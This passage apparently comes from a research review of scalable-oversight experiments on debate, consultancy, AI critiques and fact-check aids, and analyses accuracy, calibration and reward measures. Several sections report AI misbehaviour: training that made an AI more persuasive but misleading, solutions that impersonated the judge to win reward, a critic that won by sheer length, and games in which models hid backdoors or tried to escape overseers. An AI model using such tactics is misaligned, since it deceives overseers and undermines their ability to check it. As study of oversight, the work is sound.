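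The dispute is about what caused the AI to become misleading, and therefore how often ordinary RLHF would do the same. It doesn't affect the measurements of people's judgments. In all three settings, people approved more of the trained AI's outputs although it was hardly more accurate, and they caught fewer of its mistakes. The criticism also affects the programming result less. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

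Anyone who compared the two versions of the AI by approval would have trusted the wrong one. Researchers studying training should therefore measure correctness and false acceptance before and after it. They should also check that the AI could have earned its reward by being right, because otherwise only persuasion can raise approval. In one such check, Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than in the main experiment.

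### How much an AI gains by telling the truth

Training runs are expensive, so researchers would like to predict from a judging session what training would reward. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much better an AI scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. In one session, the AI argues for the right answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability p(true). In another, the AI argues for the wrong answer, and the judge gives that wrong answer a probability p(false). Then

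Agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. A difference of zero means that honesty and lying are rewarded equally, and a negative one means that lying is rewarded more. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from different sessions.

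Judge accuracy can be high even when this difference is zero. A judge who believes everything assigns a probability of 1 to whichever answer the AI argues for, so the AI gets the same reward for lying as for telling the truth. In open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to argue for, this judge would still be right on over 90% of the study's mathematics questions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer that often. Accuracy in open consultancy therefore partly measures how honest and capable today's AI is.

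Researchers who have only accept-or-reject verdicts can calculate a similar figure by subtracting the share of wrong answers accepted from the share of right answers accepted. In the invented example, before any training, this is 96 − 80 = 16 points under protocol A and 83 − 32 = 51 points under B, so an AI would gain about three times as much from being right under B as under A. Unlike overall accuracy, the figure doesn't depend on how often the AI is right, but using it still means assuming that the AI's mistakes will stay as easy to catch.

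Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also argue that earlier researchers were wrong to compare debate with ordinary consultancy on judge accuracy. Whether they are right depends on how developers reward the AI. Suppose that, as above, a judge in consultancy gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, while a judge in a debate gives 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to the wrong one. Consultancy assigns the AI the wrong answer half the time, so the judge gives the right answer an average probability of (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6, the same as in the debate. If the AI's reward is the probability itself, honesty gains it 0.2 under both protocols. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, honesty gains it 0.29 in consultancy and 0.41 in the debate.

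So with the first kind of reward, the judge's average probability for the right answer ranks the two protocols the same way the score difference does. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a squared version of the score in their experiment to avoid infinite values. The formula they give for it simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], so their objection to the earlier comparisons is weak for that version, though their objection to open consultancy still holds.

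They tested four kinds of protocol on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The highest possible score was 2:

| Protocol | Average score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

When the judge decides alone, the AI scores well if it gives the answer the judge already favours. Debate rewarded honesty slightly more than this baseline did, and consultancy rewarded it far less. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that letting the judge question the AI made the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that convincing the judge was the only goal and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, while the other AIs were told to argue for their answer as well as they could.

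The AIs in this experiment lied because the researchers instructed them to. An AI that had learned through training which lies this judge believes could have a much higher p(false), so the score difference is a starting point, and researchers would need to measure it again during training.

### When the AI outgrows its overseer

A protocol may also stop working because the AI becomes more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one language model tries to defeat another's oversight. Depending on the game, the overseer has to judge between two debaters, find a backdoor hidden in a program, identify the secret killer in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI in a simulated company from escaping.

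The outcome is the overseer's win rate, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

Overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a rating 400 points below the adversary's gives it about 9%. Each model received one rating as overseer and another as adversary in each game. The researchers then estimated how both ratings change with general ability, for which they used the models' scores on Chatbot Arena. With these estimates, they calculated the chance of successfully overseeing an AI whose general ability is 400 points higher, allowing for models of intermediate ability to serve as stepping stones:

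| Game | Estimated success | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Near zero |
| Hidden backdoor | 10.0% | Near zero |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | Near zero |

Debate has by far the highest figure, at 51.7%, but Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks between two debaters at random wins half the time. The correction for guessing used in the sandwiching experiments reduces the figure to (51.7 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 3%. On this measure, debate did no better than the other games at this gap in ability.

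A win rate can also combine different kinds of failure. To win the backdoor game, the adversary had to write a program that passed the ordinary tests, misbehaved on a chosen input and went undetected by the overseer. More capable models won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, theirs were no harder to detect. Researchers studying the overseer should therefore report the detection rate for working backdoors separately.

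The games compare models of different ability, but nobody trained these models to win. They played the adversary because they were instructed to, and they had no chance to learn an overseer's weaknesses over thousands of attempts.

### Training debaters against a judge

Direct evidence on training comes from experiments that reward AIs for winning debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves. The researchers assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would make an AI's own answers more truthful.

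In the 2026 training run by Kenton and colleagues, the AI chose its own solution to each mathematics problem, and the main outcome was how often that solution was right. After training, the researchers keep only this first solution and discard the rest of the debate. They argue that it is acceptable even for the critic to lie, as long as its attacks teach the AI to produce correct solutions. For this purpose, the judge's accuracy matters only through its effect on what the AI learns.

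They compared three sources of reward. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the key. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the fact that accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop. (They acknowledge that their analysis overstates the certainty of the two-point gain, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.)

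To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely verdicts follow correctness:

MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 means that every verdict is correct, and 0 means that verdicts have no relationship with correctness. In the invented example, protocol A scores 0.26 and protocol B scores 0.48. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. With the judge alone, MCC fell steadily. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the AI's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

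The MCC can also fall because the AI's accuracy changes, even if judges keep accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers. With those shares unchanged, the MCC of B's judges would drop from 0.48 to 0.28 if the AI's accuracy rose from 75% to 95%. This can't explain the result with the judge alone, because the AI's accuracy was falling for most of that run. Researchers should still publish both acceptance rates next to the MCC.

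A judge can even become less accurate while the AI improves. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues on mathematics problems, in which the critic learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the AI's solutions became more accurate. This is possible because training depends on which solutions earn more reward. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%, but right solutions still earn three times as much reward on average as wrong ones.

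Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge. In early runs with no word limit on its criticism, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, and the AI's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Developers who don't know the correct answers would have much less to guide them in choosing a limit.

Selecting among an AI's answers is an easier way to see what rewarding approval would do. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each problem and calculated how accurate the AI would be if it submitted the one the judge liked best out of up to 20. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic lowered approval and raised accuracy. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points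 even without a critic. The main comparison used only 28 problems, and selection can't reveal tricks that an AI would learn only through training.

Researchers with human judges could use the same method on a small scale by collecting ratings for several AI answers to each question and checking whether the highest-rated answer is right more often than one picked at random. If it isn't, rewarding the AI for high ratings is unlikely to make it more accurate, even if the judges did well on its ordinary answers.

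## What debate experiments found on each measure

Most debate experiments with human judges compare debate with consultancy and report accuracy as the main result. Several also asked judges how sure they were, which makes it possible to check whether judges who became more accurate also became better at knowing when they were right.

### Stories that judges could not read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on hard reading questions, and neither kind significantly improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues, who later used questions from the same collection, suggest several reasons. Parrish's judges could look at the story for 90 seconds, and may have learned as much by skimming it as from the debaters' extracts. The debaters never had to defend a claim beyond a single rebuttal, and judges could not question them. Michael and colleagues changed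 all these conditions at once, so their experiment can't show which change mattered.

They ran 413 sessions in 2023, using either people or GPT-4 as the debaters and consultants. All the judges were people.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
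| Average score (0 is best) | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

When the debaters were human, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and debate took fewer rounds. Debate closed 80% of the gap between guessing and the estimated accuracy ceiling of 92.5%, while consultancy closed 56%.

With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies when it argued for the wrong answer, but in only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safer than it would with a more skilled liar, and the result is weak evidence about later models.

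The timing of the experiments weakens the comparison. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers added consultancy in June and the AI debaters in July, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Judges had more practice by the summer, which would tend to favour consultancy, but other differences between the groups could have favoured debate.

A judge who answers 50% at the start and stops scores −1, so in every condition except human debate the average judge would have scored better by doing that. The penalty for long sessions explains only part of this. Without that penalty, which is 0.05 a round, the average scores are about −0.75 for human debate and −1.04 for human consultancy. The consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, but their probabilities scored no better than a constant 50% would have, because the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

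Judges were overconfident in all four conditions when they gave a probability above 90%. Even in human debate, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, slightly more often than verdicts overall (84%). Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The gap between calibration errors of 0.11 and 0.17 is uncertain because each bin contains so few sessions. When Michael and colleagues included the probabilities from every round, AI debate had the lowest calibration error. The main reason appears to be that judges had learned little, so their probabilities often stayed between 50% and 60%.

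Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories but only AI debaters, with three rounds and a limit of 900 words a session. Debaters could mark quotations as verified if they matched the text. Accuracy was as follows:

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
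| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were again 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, this time with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, which likely explains why debate worked better here than it had with GPT-4 a year earlier. For each turn, their AI wrote 16 versions, and a model that had not seen the story picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In the earlier experiment with people and GPT-4, better arguers likewise raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy.

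The human judges reported better-calibrated confidence after debates than after consultancies. Debate also remained more accurate when the researchers discarded verdicts below a confidence threshold, whatever the threshold. However, Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. They didn't use the answer key to choose them, but the 88% accuracy still comes from a better group of judges than an organisation would get without this selection.

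### Claims on which judges already had opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges with prior opinions, which people don't have about an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They answered true or false, rated their confidence, went through three rounds with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI could cite both reliable and unreliable websites, but judges saw only its arguments. There were 448 sessions of each protocol.

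| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.266 → 0.335 |

Consultancy hardly changed judges' accuracy but made their Brier score worse. The part of the score that depends only on the share of correct answers, q(1 − q), moved only from 0.237 to 0.240. Almost all of the deterioration therefore came from judges' confidence, which became a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Under debate, q(1 − q) fell from 0.233 to 0.210, which accounts for just over half of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest came from confidence that better matched whether judges were right.

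Before hearing any argument, judges had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have earned by always answering 50%. The confidence slider may be responsible. It ran from 0 to 100, and Rahman and colleagues classed ratings of up to 40 as low confidence, but on a true-or-false question, a 40% probability of being right means the judge thinks the other answer is more likely. A person who entered 20 to mean "not very sure" would be scored as if they were 80% sure their answer was wrong. This could have inflated all four Brier scores, and it could distort the comparison if a protocol changed how often people used the bottom of the scale.

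Rahman and colleagues also report how judges responded when the consultant agreed or disagreed with their first answer. From those figures one can calculate the agreement rate separately for right and wrong advice:

| Judge's answer matches the consultant's | Consultant right (218 sessions) | Consultant wrong (230 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 62% | 39% |
| After the session | 84% | 63% |

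Overall agreement with the consultant rose from 50% to 73%, while accuracy stayed near 60% and the error-detection rate fell from 61% to 37%. Judges hardly improved at telling right advice from wrong: d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, was 0.58 before the session and 0.67 after it. Their threshold for accepting advice fell sharply, and the mistakes from accepting more wrong advice cancelled out the gains from accepting more right advice.

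Rahman and colleagues report that judges who at first disagreed with the consultant switched to its answer about 60% of the time (75% when it was right and 51% when it was wrong). This is evidence against their suggestion that a consultant's disagreement often made judges resist.

It is harder to say how much of debate's 10-point lead is due to debate itself. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges were also more experienced. They did not start out much more accurate on the claims (63.2% against 61.4%), but people who reason carefully may get more from any exchange of arguments, including a consultancy. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% avoids this problem because it compares the same judges before and after each debate. It shows that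 debate helped these judges, but not that it would have beaten consultancy with an equally good group.

Debate's lead was 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 among sceptics. This difference between the groups could be due to chance, as the researchers' test of it gave a p-value of 0.13.

### Testing the result from 2026

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people know little, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. With only one decision from each person, the experiment avoids both practice effects and repeated judgments. The main comparison looks like this:

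| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

Consultancy changed more people's minds than debate did, but the changes made their answers worse about as often as better. It also raised confidence more, so a researcher who measured only confidence would have preferred consultancy.

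The improvement under debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and the change under consultancy is not. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But a significant change in only one group doesn't show that the two groups differ significantly. In a direct comparison, final answers were 8.9 points more accurate under debate than under consultancy (95% confidence interval about −6 to +24, p ≈ 0.25). A study would need about 490 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

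Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives debate a much larger advantage of 18.8 points (p ≈ 0.03), but that figure depends on the groups' starting accuracy. People who know nothing will answer a two-choice question correctly half the time on average, so a group that starts at 41.3% has probably been unlucky. If some of its members guessed again after the debate, accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if nobody had learned anything. The final 57.6% is not significantly above 50%.

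Part of the starting gap also comes from what participants already believed about the technology. Before the specific question, they had said which of two general statements they believed, for example whether anyone had ever built a supersonic aircraft. In the consultancy group 60% picked the true statement, compared with 51% in the debate group. If those who picked the true statement and those who picked the false one each count for half of their group, the starting gap falls from 10 points to 8 and debate's final lead rises to 11 points, which could still be chance (p ≈ 0.14).

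The same paper contains better evidence for debate than its headline comparison. Two further groups read debates of the same kind and answered again before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Including those answers brings the sample to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Debate therefore seems to have helped people with these questions, by about 10 points rather than 16. Its lead over consultancy is also about 10 points, but the consultancy group had only 80 people, so the comparison remains inconclusive (p ≈ 0.11).

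The consultancy and debate groups may also have differed in ways other than the protocol. Carro and colleagues adjusted payment during the study, and it averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. They wrote the true and false statements themselves, using reliable sources, but no subject experts checked the statements.

In this experiment, confidence was more useful for choosing among verdicts than for choosing between protocols. Carro and colleagues combined the main debate group with people who had read a debate before discussing it with others. Accuracy across all 217 verdicts was 61.3%. It was 75.0% for the 27.6% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, and about 56% for the rest. An organisation that acted only on the confident verdicts would therefore get a quarter of them wrong and would need another way to settle its other cases.

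The slider ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so the ratings show whether higher confidence went with higher accuracy (discrimination) but not whether the level of confidence matched the level of accuracy (calibration). Some of the confident judges may already have known the answer.

Confidence and accuracy diverged again when people discussed the question in small groups after the debate. Their confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining votes without discussion looked more promising. The researchers afterwards grouped people's votes into threes and took the majority answer, which was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%, but with 72 groups, this small advantage could easily be chance.

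### When a debate tells the judge something new

In the experiments with stories, even a poor argument could contain useful evidence, because debaters could quote from the hidden text. Debate helps less reliably when the judge has the same material as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments with AI judges covered both situations. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, when nothing was hidden, debate offered little improvement over letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

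A gap in knowledge doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In a New York University project reported in 2024, people who could not program judged debates about code, and the project did not establish that debate helped them.

The lack of verified quotations may also explain why people in the study of unfamiliar technologies reached only 58% accuracy after a debate, compared with 84% and 88% in the two studies of stories. Debaters in the technology study could make any claim about fusion reactors, and participants were told not to look anything up. In a sample debate about supersonic aircraft, one side describes Concorde's commercial service and the other maintains that no such aircraft ever worked reliably. A reader who has never heard of Concorde can only compare the two accounts. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that quotations made the difference.

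Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. Their AI judges received a problem and a stronger model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The researchers compared open consultancy with a debate in which a second copy of the stronger model criticised or endorsed the solution.

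The researchers measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores (the Fβ score with β = 1), one for accepting right solutions and one for rejecting wrong ones. A judge who accepts nearly everything scores badly on the second, however often the AI is right. In the invented example, protocols A and B differ by only two points in accuracy, but their macro-F1 scores would be 58% and 74%.

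| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

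The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. It gives the share in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of only summarising what the debaters wrote.

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected changed little. Judges got better at detecting errors, but an agreement rate would have shown this as a decline in approval.

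Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic must be better at classifying solutions than the unaided judge, and that the judge must check the criticism. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case that met both conditions. The exercise asked for a tree (a branching structure) with n points whose branch sizes add up to s. The program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples supplied with the exercise and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, n = 3 and s = 3, where the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

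In another case, a program gave a wrong result when n was 0, and the critic correctly flagged that input. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain, and rejected the criticism with high confidence. The transcript already contained the information needed for the correct verdict, so more rounds of argument would probably not have helped.

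In the successful pairings, too, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement scored about the same as those who saw the full debate, and the verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent criticism may therefore be enough for a single round of labelling. In the human debates about stories, by contrast, some judges went wrong because they stopped before either side could reply. One reason for the difference may be that AI judges could test a criticism against the code in front of them, while human judges had to rely on the other debater to expose a misleading quotation.

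The results fit the two conditions, but the evidence is limited. There were only five pairings, and in both failures the critic lacked an advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show whether either condition matters alone. The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy in the first pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same.

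### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

AI judges are cheap, so researchers would like to use them to predict how people would do. Three of the studies tested both. The table shows how far final accuracy under debate exceeded final accuracy under consultancy:

| Study | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 10 points | 22 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10 points | 19 points (Qwen2.5-7B) |
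| Carro and colleagues | 9 points | 2 points (Claude Sonnet 4) |

In two of the studies, debate's advantage over consultancy was about twice as large with an AI judge as with human judges, mainly because the AI judge did so badly in consultancy, scoring 54% and about 52%. In the third, the advantage was smaller with the AI judge than with people, so no single correction would let us predict human results from an AI judge's.

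Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before reading anything, and its accuracy fell to 79% after debate and 77% after consultancy. The human participants started close to guessing, so arguments could improve their accuracy much more. Among the other AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% after debate, three other commercial models showed no clear change, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

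Similar averages can also hide different verdicts. In the study of COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates and people were right 70.1% of the time, so on accuracy alone the model looks like an excellent substitute. But its verdict matched the human judge's on only 67.9% of the claims. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on 58%, so the model shared some of people's mistakes and made many of its own. In consultancy, their verdicts matched on 52.2% of claims, about what tossing a coin would give.

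Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o imitate participants more closely by giving it each person's age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other details. This raised the match with participants to 64.7% in consultancy but barely changed it in debate. It also raised GPT-4o's accuracy after debate to as much as 78.5%, well above the participants' own. Rahman and colleagues see this as a reason to use such judges to supervise AI, but it is a drawback when the aim is to predict what human judges would do.

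The order of the arguments can also sway an AI judge, which would be surprising in a careful person. Carro and colleagues found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42% of the time when it came second. Its average of 63% over both orders doesn't reflect its accuracy in either. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

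The AI judges' confidence was less informative than people's, at least when the researchers gave them a false belief to start from. People in the same study were more accurate when they were more confident. Gemma's confidence ratings stayed above 93 out of 100 even when its accuracy fell below 30%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more confident in answers that fitted the belief it had been given, so when that belief was false, it was more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. An organisation that kept only its confident verdicts would then have kept the less accurate ones.

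Elasky and colleagues tested no human judges, so their results can't show whether people would check a critic's claims, as the stronger models did, or summarise them, as the weaker ones did. Researchers can use AI judges to find faults in a protocol before paying for human time. To claim that the protocol works for people, they need people to judge at least a sample of the same debates, and should compare human and AI judges on error detection as well as average accuracy.

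### Results side by side

Where two figures appear under "Before or without help", they are the starting accuracies of the debate and consultancy groups. The last column compares debate with consultancy.

| Study and judges | Before or without help | After debate | After consultancy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging human debaters | About 50% | 84% | 74% | Calibration error 0.11 against 0.17 |
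| Michael and colleagues, people judging GPT-4 | About 50% | 78% | 80% | Calibration error 0.16 against 0.17 |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 88% | 78% | Better calibrated after debate |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 63%, 61% | 70% | 60% | Brier score 0.231 against 0.335 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41%, 51% | 58% | 49% | Rose by 10 points against 16 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85%, 84% | 79% | 77% | Fell by 1 point against 4 |

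## What experiments on AI-assisted checking found on each measure

In a debate, the judge compares two sides. Other aids give the judge a single answer and something to help check it, such as a written critique, a list of things to look up, quotations from sources, or a display of how sure the AI is. Experiments on these aids have measured a wider range of outcomes than debate experiments have, so their results are harder to compare.

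### Critiques written by AI

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries and tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI evaluated CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, by the bugs it caught and by whether raters preferred its critiques to human ones.

Neither finding more flaws nor preferring a critique shows that people reach the right verdict. Someone who finds more flaws may be reading more carefully or objecting to things that are fine, and raters may prefer a critique because it is thorough and confident. On performance, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the CriticGPT result as mixed: CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

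Later work on critiques has still mostly measured preference or the quality of the criticism. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence tried AI-written reviews of submitted papers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

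In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded the individual points in AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The top-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time. The three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often but raised more significant issues. An editor would need both results, but neither shows whether AI reviews lead to better decisions about which papers to publish.

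*ExCritique* (2026), a visual tool for evaluating AI-written explanations, helped people identify more problem cases than a comparison tool did, and those people were enthusiastic about using it at work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) explores having people judge critiques of critiques, partly because people often find comparing two things easier than assessing one alone. Elasky and colleagues did score the final verdict after a critique, but their judges were AI models.

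### Suggestions for what to look up

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested a milder aid, a list of questions to research. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave a final probability.

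About half of them also saw suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer, ranked by priority. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's top two suggestions were to look up the two verbs that distinguished the sentences.

People's accuracy was 73% with GPT-4's suggestions, 74% without them, and 73% for the ten people who had web search but no AI. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without reading them.

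Scores varied little within the two main groups, which suggests that many people mostly followed the AI, since anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 36 out of 48. The standard deviation was about two questions in the group without the suggestions and three in the group with them, compared with about six among the ten people who had no AI help. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main groups, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to measure the spread precisely.

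People became surer of the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The published averages and regression coefficients allow a rough estimate of how far they moved over the whole session, from before they saw the AI's answer to after their research. A judge who started at 50% and moved by the average amount would end with these probabilities for the AI's answer:

| | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
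|---|---|---|
| AI right | 85% | 88% |
| AI wrong | 78% | 78% |

People moved further towards the AI's right answers than towards its wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. The suggestions didn't improve that ability. They made people slightly less sure of the right answers and didn't change how sure people were of the wrong ones.

Measuring only confidence would have led to the wrong conclusions. The rise in confidence would have looked like a sign that people had checked the AI's answers and found them sound. People given the suggestions ended up less sure of the AI on average than the other group, which would have looked like healthy caution, but all of their extra doubt was about right answers.

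Even the average probability given to the correct answer can be misleading. Suppose a judge gives every AI answer a 60% chance of being right before doing any research and an 80% chance afterwards. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the average probability given to the correct answer rises from 55% to 65%, although the judge still accepts every answer and catches no errors.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that people may have taken support for any of the AI's claims as support for its final answer. A judge who weighed evidence well would, on average, become less sure of a wrong answer as the research went on. But the sources they found may also have been misleading or too technical for the people reading them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a larger group to research the same questions without seeing the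 AI's answer.

Research guidance may still work, even though these suggestions failed. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help a non-expert, although each question that the AI got wrong had at least one useful suggestion. The unhelpful suggestions may also have taken time that people would otherwise have spent following their own leads.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-check people should see. They collected 1,918 sentences from replies Google's chatbot gave to real users. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

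The AI fact-checker broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

The experiment compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table shows three of the groups. The agreement rates and the 45% come from combining the published figures.

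| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where AI was right | Accuracy where AI was wrong | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67% | 71% | 62% | 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 79% | 64% | 62% |
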